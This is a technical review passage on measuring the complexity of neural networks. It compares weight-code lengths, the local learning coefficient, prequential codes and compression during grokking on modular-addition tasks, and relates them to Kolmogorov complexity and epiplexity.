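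Koike-Akino also searched a language model, SmolLM2-135M, for function-preserving changes that shorten its compressed file. Under zstd, the search saved 14,416 bytes out of about 208 MB (0.007%). The same edited network was 6.1 kB smaller under gzip and 0.3 kB smaller under ZipNN. Allowing small changes to the outputs raised the zstd saving to about 21%, so the changes that preserve the function exactly account for very little of what zstd could save.

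Weight changes that preserve the function mathematically may still alter its outputs on a computer. Reordering the units reorders a sum, which can change its last digit. Rescaling by a power of two changes only the exponents, but rescaling by three forces the computer to round the mantissas. Koike-Akino therefore counts a change as strictly exact only if the stored network's outputs on test inputs stay identical.

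### Rescaling and the argument against flatness

Rescaling the weights can change the curvature of the loss. Suppose a single unit has one input weight w and one output weight v, and the excess loss is ½(wv − 1)². Every pair with wv = 1 is optimal, and the sum of the curvatures there is w² + v². This sum is 2 for the pair (1, 1) and about 10,000 for (100, 0.01), although both pairs give the same function.

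Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used such rescalings to criticise a popular argument. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had proposed in 1997 that a flat minimum, one surrounded by a large region of low loss, takes few bits to describe and should therefore generalise well. Dinh and colleagues show that three ways of measuring flatness fail for ReLU networks:

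- Curvature: rescaling can raise both the largest curvature and the sum of the curvatures beyond any limit.
- The largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the minimum: rescaling can shrink one layer until setting all its weights to zero falls within that distance. The network's output would then be constant, so the measured rise is large for any network that does much better than a constant.
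- The volume of the connected low-loss region: this is infinite for every minimum with nonzero layers. In the example, the region is a strip along the curve wv = 1 whose width shrinks as 1/w. Its area between w = 1 and w = W is proportional to log W, which has no upper limit.

The same argument applies to any measure that uses one fixed scale for changes in all weights, such as one that rounds every weight with the same step. With a step of 0.1, rounding leaves the pair (1, 1) unchanged but turns the output weight 0.01 into zero, so the unit no longer affects the output. Keeping the product as accurate as it was near (1, 1) would require a step 50 to 100 times finer, which adds about six bits for every weight that shares it. In a large network, the other units dilute the error from one rescaled unit, but a large enough c still has the same effect.

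Hinton and van Camp's noisy-weight code gives each weight its own precision, but its prior still sets a fixed scale. If the prior has standard deviation 1 and the first unit's weights (1, −1 and 1) each tolerate noise of 0.1, coding the unit takes about 10 bits. After rescaling by c = 10, the input weights are ±10 and tolerate noise of 1, while the output weight is 0.1 and tolerates noise of 0.01. Coding the unit then takes about 150 bits, mostly because weights of ±10 are very improbable under the prior. If the sender and receiver had rescaled the prior as well, the length would still be about 10 bits because, as Dinh and colleagues note, the Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

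However, rescaling can't make every minimum flat. When wv = 1, w² + v² is at least 2, so the pair (1, 1) is already as flat as possible. *Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) similarly argues that rescaling whole layers leaves the ratios between curvatures within a layer unchanged, so some sharp minima stay sharp. One might therefore compare networks by the flattest weights that give each network's function.

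This remedy depends on how the network represents its weights. Under weight normalisation, for example, a network stores the length of each weight vector separately from a second vector that gives only its direction. Multiplying this second vector by α does not change the function but divides the curvatures with respect to that vector by α², so a large enough α makes them as small as one likes. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) adds that newer "scale-invariant" flatness measures are invariant only to rescaling whole layers, and can still change when individual units are rescaled.

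Dinh and colleagues show that sharp minima can generalise well, but they do not show that ordinary training ends at weights as unbalanced as (100, 0.01). If the starting weights and the optimiser keep the layers balanced, flatness may still be useful for comparing networks trained in the same way.

### Why λ does not change under rescaling

In the single-unit example, the low-loss strip is about seven times narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), so specifying the strip within a small ball of fixed size takes about 2.8 more bits. This difference is the same at every small ε. Halving ε adds half a bit at both points, so λ is 1/2 at both.

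Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Near the trained weights, such a change multiplies volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which may change the volume at a given ε but not the exponent λ. If the inverse is not smooth, λ can change. For example, writing a weight w as η³ turns an excess loss of w² into η⁶ and lowers λ from 1/2 to 1/6. The inverse here is the cube root, which is not smooth at zero.

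Rescaling a hidden unit doesn't change λ, but λ is lower because the unit can be rescaled. Each hidden unit has one direction in which its weights can move without changing the function. The three-unit network has nine weights and three of these free directions, and its loss rises quadratically in the other six, so λ is 6/2 = 3. Without the free directions it would be 9/2 = 4½. In a layer of 512 ReLU units, the reduction is 256.

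Permutations don't lower λ, because they move the weights to separate points in weight space that generally aren't joined by a path of equally good weights. They create up to 512! copies of the same low-loss region, which multiplies the total volume by a constant.

### Why the estimate can change anyway

The sampler that estimates the LLC penalizes Euclidean distance from the trained weights, with strength γ. In the single-unit example, the curvature across the low-loss strip is w² + v², so the formula for a quadratic bowl gives the values below. The second column uses nβ = 30 and γ = 300, as in the Pythia experiments, and the third uses the theoretical temperature for 50,000 examples.

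| Weights | Estimate with nβ = 30, γ = 300 | Estimate with nβ = 4,600, γ = 1 | True λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| (100, 0.01) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

With a strong penalty and a high temperature, the estimate of λ rises sixfold along a path where neither the function nor λ itself changes. At the theoretical temperature the effect is negligible here, because the curvature is far larger than γ/(nβ) at all three points.

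The values in the table assume perfect sampling. In practice, the upper limit on the step size is inversely proportional to the largest curvature, so the steps at (100, 0.01) have to be about 5,000 times smaller than at (1, 1). A chain of the same length may then be too short to adequately sample any other weights with gentler curvature.

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, rescaled two adjacent layers of small ReLU networks, using factors that spanned eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed the same within statistical error. But they used the known factor to set the sampler's step sizes for each layer by hand. They acknowledge that this isn't possible in practice, where the sampler would have to learn suitable step sizes. Even ideal step sizes would not remove the effect of the penalty shown in the table. The experiment therefore shows that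 the estimate can be invariant under favourable conditions, but it doesn't establish that published estimates are invariant.

### Copies and dead units

Duplicating a unit adds weights, so it isn't a change of coordinates, and the invariance theorem doesn't apply. In the three-unit network, duplication brings the number of weights to twelve. Five directions are free. Four of them each rescale one unit, and the fifth changes how the output weight is divided between the two copies. The loss still rises quadratically in six directions, which contributes 3 to λ as before.

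In the one remaining direction, the copies turn apart, and one switches on slightly too early and the other slightly too late. If they turn by an amount a, the output is wrong by roughly a, but only on a fraction of inputs proportional to a. The average squared error therefore grows as a³. It stays below ε as long as a is below about ε^(1/3), so this direction adds 1/3 to λ. This brings λ to 3⅓, although the function is the same.

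A dead unit's effect on λ depends on why it is dead. If its input weights are −1 and −1, all three of its weights can move a little without changing the output, and λ stays at 3. A unit with input weights 1 and −3 and an output weight of zero also contributes nothing to the output, but its output weight has to stay near zero, which raises λ by 1/2 to 3½. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different λ if they have different numbers of units or store the function differently.

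Weight codes usually become longer in all these cases. In the modular-addition transformer, a hidden unit has 128 input weights and 128 output weights. At 2.1 bits per weight, copying a unit adds about 540 bits if the code treats weights as independent. A codec such as zstd may shorten the copied input weights to a few bytes if the file stores them next to each other.

### Prequential codes depend on the starting weights

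The length of a prequential code depends on the training run, so editing the weights afterwards can't change it. Regret and excess description length also depend on the final network, but only through its predictions, so edits that preserve the function don't change them either.

Edits before training are different. Permuting the starting weights merely permutes the whole run, apart from rounding in the arithmetic. Rescaling them changes how fast the network learns. Suppose the single unit starts with wv = 1, the input is 1, and every label is 2. After one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, the results are:

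| Starting weights | Product after one step | Extra bits for the next label |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.02 | 0.7 |
| (10, 0.1) | 2.00 | 0.0 |
| (100, 0.01) | 101 | about 7,000 |

The last column gives the extra code length compared with a perfect prediction, if the code uses a normal distribution with variance 1 centred on the predicted value. All three networks predict the first label equally well, but one then learns slowly, one learns at once and one overshoots. Changing the optimiser or learning rate would also change the lengths. So would weight normalisation, although it doesn't restrict which functions the network can compute. The prequential code length therefore depends on how the starting weights represent the function, but not on how the final weights do.

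A checkpoint without its training process has no prequential length, and neither does a network whose weights someone wrote by hand, for example to add modulo 113. One could train a second network on the outputs of such a network, but the code length would measure how quickly the second network learns. Requential coding can give an approximate code length for a given generative network by using it as the teacher. This length depends on the teacher only through its probabilities, so function-preserving edits to a fixed teacher don't change it.

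*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) defines a description length that covers handwritten networks. It is the length of the shortest sequence of symbols that reproduces the network's weights, with a shorthand allowed for repeated passages. For a network built from a short program, the paper bounds this length using the program's length and number of variables. The measure doesn't require a training run, but it still depends on the particular network, and another network that computes the same function may need a longer sequence.

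### Codes that remove symmetries

A sender can avoid wasting bits on symmetries by agreeing with the receiver on a standard version of each network. To remove the order of the hidden units, Basu and Varshney describe each layer by counts:

1. For the first input weight, the sender transmits how many units have each possible value.
2. Within each group of units that share a value, the sender transmits how many have each value of the second input weight, and so on.
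3. The receiver reconstructs the units and lists them in an agreed order.
4. The sender encodes the next layer using that order.

With an arithmetic coder, the expected length for such a layer is within two bits of the theoretical minimum. The saving is slightly smaller if some units have identical input weights, because swapping them doesn't change the list.

To account for rescaling, the sender can set the size of one nonzero weight in each unit to 1 and transmit only that weight's sign. In the feedforward block of the modular-addition transformer, this removes 512 of the 131,072 numbers, or 0.4%.

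Researchers more often use the symmetry to make rounding easier. *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (2019) rescales units so that the weights of neighbouring layers cover similar ranges, which would bring (100, 0.01) back to (1, 1). *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) describes the aim as choosing the scales that minimise rounding noise. *Permute, Quantize, and Fine-tune* (2020) reorders units so that groups of neighbouring weights fit a small codebook better, and *Motion-Compensated Weight Compression* (2026) reorders them so that one layer's weights can be used to predict the next layer's. These methods shorten the code, but they give all equivalent networks the same code length only if the search always finds the same best version.

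Rotations offer larger savings than permutations because a rotation takes many more numbers to specify. He and colleagues apply the bits-back argument to transformers pruned with SliceGPT, which have a rotational symmetry that ordinary transformers lack. The sender turns the weights to a standard orientation, then applies a random rotation chosen using bits from the message encoded so far. The receiver can work out the rotation from the rotated weights and recover those bits. A rotation in D dimensions saves as many bits as D(D − 1)/2 stored numbers take up.

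He and colleagues calculate a saving of about 10% for the transformer blocks alone. The measured saving for whole models is 3 to 5%, because the input and output layers don't benefit. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) puts the saving at up to 5 to 7%. Rounding errors in the recovered rotation slightly alter the network. For example, they raised the perplexity of a version of the language model OPT-6.7B that had been pruned by 20% from 11.63 to 11.71. The sender can transmit corrections for the largest errors.

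A Bayesian mixture code would remove all symmetries, because it adds up the probabilities of all weight vectors that give the same function. Nobody can compute it for a realistic network, so practical codes remove only the symmetries their designers know about. For example, two transformers could add modulo 113 using different sets of five frequencies. They would give the same answers, but reordering and rescaling the units wouldn't turn one network into the other.

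## Do the measures distinguish a memorised table from a learned rule?

A network that groks modular addition first memorises its training answers and later computes them with a rule. Its architecture, training data and number of weights stay the same, so a measure that responds to algorithmic simplicity should be lower once the network uses the rule. But weight decay also shrinks the weights during this time, and a lower value may reflect only the smaller weights.

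### Compressing networks that grok

DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. The transformers had the same width, number of heads and feed-forward size as the one Nanda and colleagues analysed. Those for addition and multiplication had one layer and trained on 20% of the questions, while those for subtraction and division had two layers and trained on 30%. To find a network's compressed size at any point in training, DeMoss and colleagues used this procedure:

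1. Choose a threshold τ and a step size Δ.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition to every weight matrix. This writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Keep the strongest patterns until they make up a share τ of the total strength.
3. Store these patterns instead of the matrix if they take fewer numbers. For a 128 × 512 matrix, they do if no more than 102 patterns remain.
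4. Round all stored numbers to multiples of Δ.
5. Discard the result if the loss on the training questions has changed by ε or more.
6. Compress the result with bzip2 and record its size.
7. Try other values of τ and Δ, and keep the smallest file. Bayesian optimisation, a search method that learns from earlier attempts, suggests the values to try.

They compared networks trained without regularisation with networks trained using weight decay, weight noise and a penalty on spectral entropy together. The noise was added to the weights whenever the network made a prediction, so that it couldn't store information in very small differences between weights. Spectral entropy is the entropy of a matrix's singular values after scaling them to add up to one, and its exponential is the matrix's effective rank. Ten equal singular values give an effective rank of 10, while one large value and nine tiny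 ones give an effective rank close to 1.

On all four tasks, the compressed size of the regularised networks rose while they memorised their training answers and fell as they generalised. The unregularised networks also memorised their answers but never generalised, and their compressed size mostly stayed high. DeMoss and colleagues conclude that a transition from high to low complexity is the central mechanism behind grokking.

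### How small do the files become?

Applying bzip2 to the unaltered weights gave an almost flat curve. It dipped slightly at about 1,000 steps, when the regularised networks generalised, but DeMoss and colleagues suspect that the regularisers may simply have left patterns in the weights that bzip2 compresses well. Rounding without the low-rank step produced files about twice as large as those from the full procedure. It still showed the rise and fall in the fully regularised networks, but not for addition and subtraction in networks trained with weight decay alone. The choice of compressor can therefore affect whether a network seems to become simpler.

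DeMoss and colleagues show the file sizes only in graphs, but they report that their method compresses 30 to 40 times better than naive approaches. For a one-layer network with about 227,000 weights, this implies roughly the following sizes:

| Description | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Training answers for addition (20% of the questions) | 2.2 kB |
| All 12,769 answers | 10.9 kB |
| Network after low-rank approximation, rounding and bzip2 | 19–30 kB |
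| Network after rounding and bzip2 | 40–60 kB |
| Network after lossless compression only | 750–900 kB |

The ratio of 30 to 40 presumably applies to the most compressible networks, the regularised ones after they have generalised. Even these take about two to three times as many bits as the complete answer table, and roughly ten times as many as the training answers. Most of the file must therefore describe something other than the rule or the memorised answers. The evidence that the network has become simpler is the change in file size during training, not the final size alone.

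The main experiments also used a generous tolerance, ε = 1. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability has a loss of 4.73, so the tolerance allows the compressed network to move about a fifth of the way to random guessing. The same tolerance would allow the table to omit 21% of its answers, which would shrink it from 10.9 to 8.6 kB. The check also covers only the training questions, so a compressed network could pass it and still have lost some accuracy on the others.

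DeMoss and colleagues argue that the minimum description length principle determines the best ε, the one that gives the shortest two-part code. But with networks of this size, the shortest message contains no useful network. It consists of weights all set to zero, which compress to almost nothing, and the training answers, which take 2.2 kB. Among the trained networks, the regularised ones had the shortest total description, but by these estimates it was still far longer than the answers alone.

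The generalisation bounds were vacuous for the same reason. With 2,554 training questions, a bound of the form DeMoss and colleagues use is informative only if the network fits into about 0.64 kB, so the files would have to shrink by another factor of 30 to 50. DeMoss and colleagues say they did not seek the tightest possible bounds. But even a perfect code for a network that had memorised random answers would take 2.2 kB, so only a code that captured the rule could make the bound informative.

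DeMoss and colleagues also plotted the final size against ε and fitted the curve a log ε + b. If the curve fits well, each halving of ε adds the same number of bits. In an ideal code for small ε, this number would be λ, so the slope a may be more informative about the network than its size at ε = 1. They do not make this connection.

### Does a low-rank code favour networks trained to have low rank?

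DeMoss and colleagues get smaller files with their regularisation than with weight decay alone. This is expected, because training with noisy weights makes rounding less harmful and penalising spectral entropy makes low-rank approximation more effective.

The fall in file size during a single training run is harder to dismiss, because the regularisation stays the same. But once a network has fitted its training answers, the gradient of the training loss is close to zero, and the regularisation largely determines how the weights change. The file might then shrink even if the network never found a rule. Training the same networks on random answers, where there is no rule to find, could test this. DeMoss and colleagues don't include this control, so we can't tell how much of the fall comes from regularisation alone.

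Networks trained with weight decay alone provide better evidence, because their training did not directly penalise high rank. DeMoss and colleagues imply that their full procedure also detects the rise and fall in these networks, even where rounding alone misses it. This would make sense for addition, because the sines and cosines that represent the inputs fit into a low-rank matrix, while a table of arbitrary answers has no such structure.

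But even this success depends on how the network implements the rule. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks on modular addition with different learning rules, which are ways of assigning credit for a correct answer to individual neurons. The networks learned the same periodic algorithm, but the part that carried it out ranged from a small group of neurons to nearly all of them. Its size varied much more between learning rules than between random seeds. An algorithm spread over more neurons leaves more weights to encode, so a weight code would probably give these networks different description lengths.

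### The local learning coefficient during grokking

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues explain grokking as a move from a region of weights with a high LLC to one with a low LLC. They tested this on networks with one hidden layer of units that square their input. Most of the networks were trained on 40% of the questions for addition modulo 53. The LLC estimate peaked after the network had fitted its training answers, then declined as accuracy on unseen questions rose. It closely followed the loss on unseen questions, although it was computed using only training data. The main graph averages 100 training runs, and the pattern was similar for other moduli, widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay.

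The sum of the curvatures showed almost the same pattern as the LLC estimate until the networks had generalised. It then rose, while the estimate kept falling before levelling off. Cullen and colleagues take this as evidence that curvature does not fully measure complexity. However, the sum and the estimate could also diverge without any change in λ. With their settings of nβ = 30 and γ = 5, the formula for a quadratic bowl implies that the estimate mostly counts directions with a curvature above about 0.17. If a few directions become much steeper while many others drop below this level, the sum rises and the estimate falls.

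The final LLC estimate grew linearly with the modulus and with the number of hidden units, although networks of every width generalised. Cullen and colleagues had predicted this from a formula for a network with K hidden units and modulus p:

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

Each hidden unit has 2p input weights and p output weights. Rescaling these weights against each other leaves the output unchanged, which removes one direction per unit. The formula assumes that all other directions affect the function independently. For K = 1,024 and p = 53, it gives λ = 80,896 for a network that has learned the rule, which is almost the same as the λ of a regular model with as many weights (81,408, half the number of weights).

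The paper also derives lower and upper limits on λ for a network that has memorised its answers. For the same sizes, these are 2,783 and 27,136, so the memorising network seems to have the lower λ, contrary to the proposed explanation of grokking. However, the two results describe different models, because the limits for memorisation treat the input weights as fixed and count only the output weights, while the formula for generalisation counts both. Cullen and colleagues also warn that the true λ of a trained network may be lower than the formula gives. The true value would fall below the upper limit for memorisation if the network effectively used no more than 343 of its 1,024 units. The evidence that the LLC falls during grokking therefore comes from the estimates, not from these formulas.

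Cullen and colleagues treat the scale of their estimates as unknown and compare only trends. The straight lines therefore support the claim that λ grows in proportion to width, but not the value of 80,896.

The growth of λ with width makes architectures hard to compare. Under the formula, doubling the number of hidden units doubles λ, although the answers stay the same. A wide network that has learned the rule can therefore have a higher λ than a narrow network that has memorised its answers. Increasing the modulus from 53 to 113 more than doubles λ, although the Python program for the task becomes just one character longer. Dividing λ by the number of weights would remove most of the dependence on width, but adding unused weights would then lower the result. The LLC may still show when a particular network changes from memorising to generalising, provided the task, architecture and sampling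 settings stay the same.

### Counting linear pieces and measuring weight norms

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, followed two other measures through grokking. One was the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). The other, the linear mapping number, estimates how many different linear functions a network combines:

1. Take two inputs and move from one to the other in a straight line.
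2. Check how close the output comes to changing in a straight line as well.
3. Repeat this for all pairs of inputs and enter the results in a table.
4. Use the table's eigenvalues to estimate how many groups the inputs form, if inputs connected by straight lines belong to the same group.

A network that computes a single linear function has a linear mapping number of 1, whatever its weights are. Liu and colleagues trained small networks on addition modulo 31, combining permutations of four objects, and bitwise XOR of five-digit binary numbers. As the networks moved from memorisation to generalisation, the linear mapping number fell steadily. It had a nearly linear relation to the test loss, while the weight norm had a more complicated one.

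In the XOR task, after the network had generalised, the linear mapping number rose again from about 15 to about 20 and then fell. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network switched between two methods. For each of the five digits, it can treat the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) as one case or as two, which gives 5 × 3 = 15 or 5 × 4 = 20 cases. If they are right, the measure depends on the method a network uses, even when both methods give the same answers.

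Liu and colleagues propose the linear mapping number as a counterpart of Kolmogorov complexity for neural networks. To interpret it as information, they multiply it by the size of one linear function. In the XOR network, a linear function from the first hidden layer to the output has 100 × 32 = 3,200 coefficients, so 15 of them have 48,000. The network has only about 13,200 weights between those layers, so this description would be longer than a list of the weights. The measure is also low before training, when the network is nearly linear, and it showed the gradual fall only in the first hidden layer.

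The weight norm is also flawed, because it doesn't simply measure how much a network has memorised. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) finds that the delay before generalisation grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the norms of the memorising and generalising solutions. At memorisation, the paper's norm measure was about 9,600 for multiplication modulo 97 but only about 3,900 for addition, although the two tables contain the same number of answers. The gap is also surprising because, apart from products with zero, multiplication modulo 97 is addition modulo 96 with the numbers renamed.

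None of these experiments computed a prequential code for the same networks.

### Prequential codes when generalisation comes late

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* notes that a prequential code requires an explicit rule for when to stop training. If a network generalises long after it memorises its training data, the stopping rule can largely determine the code length.

Suppose a sender encodes all 12,769 answers for addition modulo 113, and the network is no better than guessing until it generalises. With long training, it might generalise once it has 20% of the answers, a share that was enough in the experiments of DeMoss and colleagues. With short training, it would need more. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained networks on 20% of the questions for addition modulo 97 and notes that with larger shares they generalise without the usual delay. If we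 assume that short training works from 50% onwards and that a single pass never works, the code lengths are:

| Training before each block | Answers encoded by guessing | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| One update per answer, no repetition | 12,769 | 10.9 kB |
| Stop soon after fitting the known answers | 6,400 | 5.5 kB |
| Continue for tens of thousands of passes | 2,554 | 2.2 kB |

All three codes use the same architecture and data. The real lengths could be greater if the network is confidently wrong. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* ended each training run when the network had made almost no progress for three passes. This rule is reasonable for recognising digits, but here it would probably stop training soon after memorisation, as in the second row.

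The sender could instead choose the stopping time separately for each block. Specifying one of 1,000 saved copies of the network takes only ten bits, but the sender and receiver still have to agree on how long to train.

The length of the prequential code also depends on the learning rate and on how the inputs are represented. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), networks trained on 3,225 questions for addition modulo 127 found the rule at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorised their answers at 0.005. Encoding the next 1,000 answers would take almost no bits with a network that found the rule and about 7,000 bits with one that memorised. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) cites a demonstration by Pearce and colleagues that a network generalises immediately if its inputs already represent the numbers as points on a circle.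 The prequential code would then be much shorter, but only because the learner already contains part of the solution.

Not all tasks have this problem. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* also trained networks on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether the number of ones among a few relevant digits is odd. In all 15 runs, the networks generalised no later than they memorised, so the exact stopping rule should matter much less for tasks like this.

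Even with long training, the prequential length doesn't distinguish the memorising network from the generalising one. If both come from the same training run on 2,554 answers, the same message of about 17,400 bits describes both, apart from a few bits that specify when to stop training. Both networks also fit the training answers almost perfectly, so their regret is about 17,400 bits too. Yang and colleagues' theorem about regret doesn't apply here, because its condition fails under strong memorisation.

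Excess description length distinguishes a memorised table from a learned rule, but it is higher for the rule, so it doesn't measure simplicity. It subtracts the number of bits needed to encode 2,554 new answers, which is at least 17,400 for the memorising network and almost zero for the generalising one. The result is zero or less for the table and about 17,400 bits for the rule, even though a 160-bit program can compute the rule. The value for the rule is high because the network needed thousands of training answers to learn it.

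### Simple and complex features in images

Prequential coding may be more informative about which of several patterns a network will learn. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues proposed that a network prefers the pattern that gives the shortest two-part code for its training data. The network should therefore learn a simple pattern from a small dataset and a more complex but more accurate one from a large dataset.

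They tested this with images of handwritten digits. The network had to say whether the digit was at least 5, and it could use three features:

- The shape of the digit, which determined the label except for some deliberate errors.
- The colour of the digit, red or green. Its relation to the label was reversed in some of the images, which formed a second group.
- A watermark in the last column of pixels, which showed which group an image belonged to. Each group had its own set of up to 100 random patterns, so a network had to memorise the patterns to use them.

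The first experiment had no useful watermark. Colour gave the right label for 75% of the images, while shape could in principle give it for all of them. A model that uses only colour therefore leaves about 0.81 bits per label to encode. If a model that recognises shapes takes 2,000 more bits to describe, it should become better after about 2,500 labels.

In the second experiment, some labels did not match the digit shown, so shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. Colour alone did not predict the label, but colour and the watermark together determined it exactly. The network had to memorise 100 patterns, 50 for each group. The theory predicted that networks would rely on shape for medium-sized datasets and switch to the watermark for large ones.

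To predict the switch, Marty and colleagues measured the description length of each pattern. For each one, they shuffled all the other features so that a network could learn only that pattern, then trained the network on datasets of increasing size. They took the description length to be the area between the curve of loss on new examples and its final value, which is much like excess description length. They also included partly trained networks as candidates, since a network that recognises shapes only roughly may give the shortest total code for a small dataset.

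They then trained new networks on the original images. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and measured how far the network's accuracy fell. Across all the settings they tried, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The switch from colour to shape came earlier when colour was less reliable, and the switch from shape to watermark came later when there were more patterns to memorise. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

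This is a real prediction, because the description lengths came from networks trained on one feature at a time. But the same architecture and training method produced both the predicted and the observed switching points, so the result may mean little more than that features a network learns quickly alone are also learned quickly alongside others. None of the tasks was designed to produce grokking.

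The description lengths also depend on the learner. For modular addition, a table of answers is longer than the 160-bit Python program once it has 24 entries, so a sender who could use Python would switch to the rule at that point. The networks discussed above needed thousands of answers to learn the rule.

In the second image experiment, the memorised watermarks may even be simpler than the digit shapes. If the receiver already has the images, specifying how 100 watermark patterns divide into two groups of 50 takes only about 96 bits, and a short program can combine the group with the colour. Without the images, listing the patterns would take another 400 bytes. Nobody knows a comparably short program that reliably recognises handwritten digits. The networks nevertheless needed fewer examples to learn to use the shapes than to memorise the watermarks, so the shapes were simpler as measured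 by the prequential code.

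## Does the simplest program get the shortest code?

Program length and code length can disagree far more than they do for the watermarks and digit shapes, and in either direction.

### Tables that only look random

A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell apart from coin tosses. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography relies on them. Suppose we use one with a 128-bit seed to pick an answer for each of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. We then train the modular-addition transformer until it memorises the whole table. A program containing the generator and the seed might take 300 bytes, while the table takes 10.9 kB.

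A prequential code for these answers can't be noticeably shorter than the table. Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by Yao that if no fast program can tell a string from coin tosses, then no fast program can predict its next bit noticeably better than guessing. A network in training is a fast program, so it can't predict the answers noticeably better than guessing either, whatever its architecture, optimiser or stopping time, unless someone has built the seed into it.

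Weight codes do no better. If we could round and compress the trained network to 8 kB and still recover every answer, training and compressing a network would be a fast test for pseudorandomness. Fewer than one in 2^23,000 truly random tables fit into 8 kB, so a table that did would almost certainly come from the generator. A secure generator passes every fast test, so such compression is impossible. The same argument applies to measures that aren't codes, such as LLC estimates. If they were typically lower for pseudorandom tables than for random ones, they would also distinguish the two kinds of table.

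If secure generators exist, then, no measure that we can compute in reasonable time follows program length in every case.

One can also fill the weights themselves from a generator. The feed-forward block of the modular-addition transformer has 131,072 weights. If they follow a Gaussian and we want to preserve the function they happen to compute, the approximate sizes are:

| Description of the pseudorandom weights | Size |
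|---|---|
| Program with generator and seed | 1 kB |
| Rounding at Δ = σ, then entropy coding | 34 kB |
| λ log₂ n for a million examples | 163 kB |
| Lossless compression of 32-bit weights | 435 kB |

The third row uses λ = 65,280, which holds if rescaling the 512 hidden units is the only way to change the weights without changing the function. A prequential code might be shorter than these weight codes, because a student network could approximate the outputs without recovering the weights.

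A sender who knows the seed can transmit it. The generalisation bounds of Lotfi and colleagues depend on this, since the receiver regenerates millions of starting weights from a short seed. But someone who has only the weight file can't find the seed and has to treat the weights as noise.

### Short codes without a clean rule

A table of a few random answers has a short code, which correctly reflects its low Kolmogorov complexity. But a short description need not contain a rule. If a network has only a few possible inputs, every function it could compute has a short description.

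A function can also follow a rule almost everywhere and still have no clean algorithm. Suppose a network adds modulo 113 correctly except on ten questions, where its answers are arbitrary. Listing the ten questions takes about 115 bits, and listing the wrong answers takes another 68. With the Python program, the total is about 43 bytes, far less than the 10.9 kB table. The network is right 99.92% of the time, so the exceptions may barely affect its average loss.

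The shortest code may even use a wrong rule. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except for century years that are not divisible by 400. The Python test `y%4==0` gives the wrong answer for three years in every 400. Adding the missing conditions takes about 25 characters, or 200 bits. A sender who uses the short test can instead treat its "yes" answers as 97% reliable, which adds 0.049 bits per label on average. The correct rule gives the shorter two-part code only after about 4,100 labels. If all the examples come from the years 1901 to 2099, the short test is always right, and the longer one never gives a shorter code, however many labels there are.

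This hardly matters for predicting the average error on similar data, but it matters a good deal to someone who takes a short code as evidence that the network will handle rare inputs correctly.

### Why computing time matters

Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on how long a program runs. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* uses a version that counts only programs that finish within a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory. This version is computable, at least in principle, because one can try every program up to a given length and stop those that exceed the limits. As the limits grow, its value falls towards the ordinary Kolmogorov complexity.

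The pseudorandom table is still simple under a limit on running time, because the generator is fast once one has the seed. Finding the seed is slow. There are 2^128 candidates, and a computer that tried 10^18 of them per second would need about ten trillion years. Finzi and colleagues therefore consider an observer who has limited computing time and does not know the seed. For this observer, the data contain both time-bounded entropy, which remains unpredictable, and learnable structure, which epiplexity measures.

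Cellular automata show that this structure may depend little on program length. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so a table of eight bits specifies the whole rule, and the rule's number is that table read in binary. Finzi and colleagues compare rules 15, 30 and 54. All three have tiny programs, but the learned information differs greatly between them.

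| Rule | Next value of a cell | Predicting the row many steps later |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Easy: the row moves sideways and flips at each step |
| 30 | Left XOR (centre OR right) | Hard: the result looks random, with little to learn |
| 54 | Centre XOR (left OR right) | Partly possible: there are recurring patterns to learn |

An observer with unlimited time could ignore these differences and apply the eight-bit rule as often as necessary. A network with a fixed number of layers can't do this if there are too many steps, so it has to find shortcuts. Rule 15 has a shortcut that takes almost no information to describe. Rule 30 has no evident shortcut, so the network learns little. Under rule 54, the network can learn how patterns move and interact, and this knowledge may take far more bits to describe than the rule itself.

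Finzi and colleagues make the same point about Conway's Game of Life, an automaton on a two-dimensional grid. Its rules are very short, but they produce many kinds of moving objects. An observer who can't simulate every step benefits from learning these objects and their behaviour. The trained network may therefore contain more structure than the program that generated its data. Such a network may have a long code because it had too few layers to run the short program, and not necessarily because training failed to find it.

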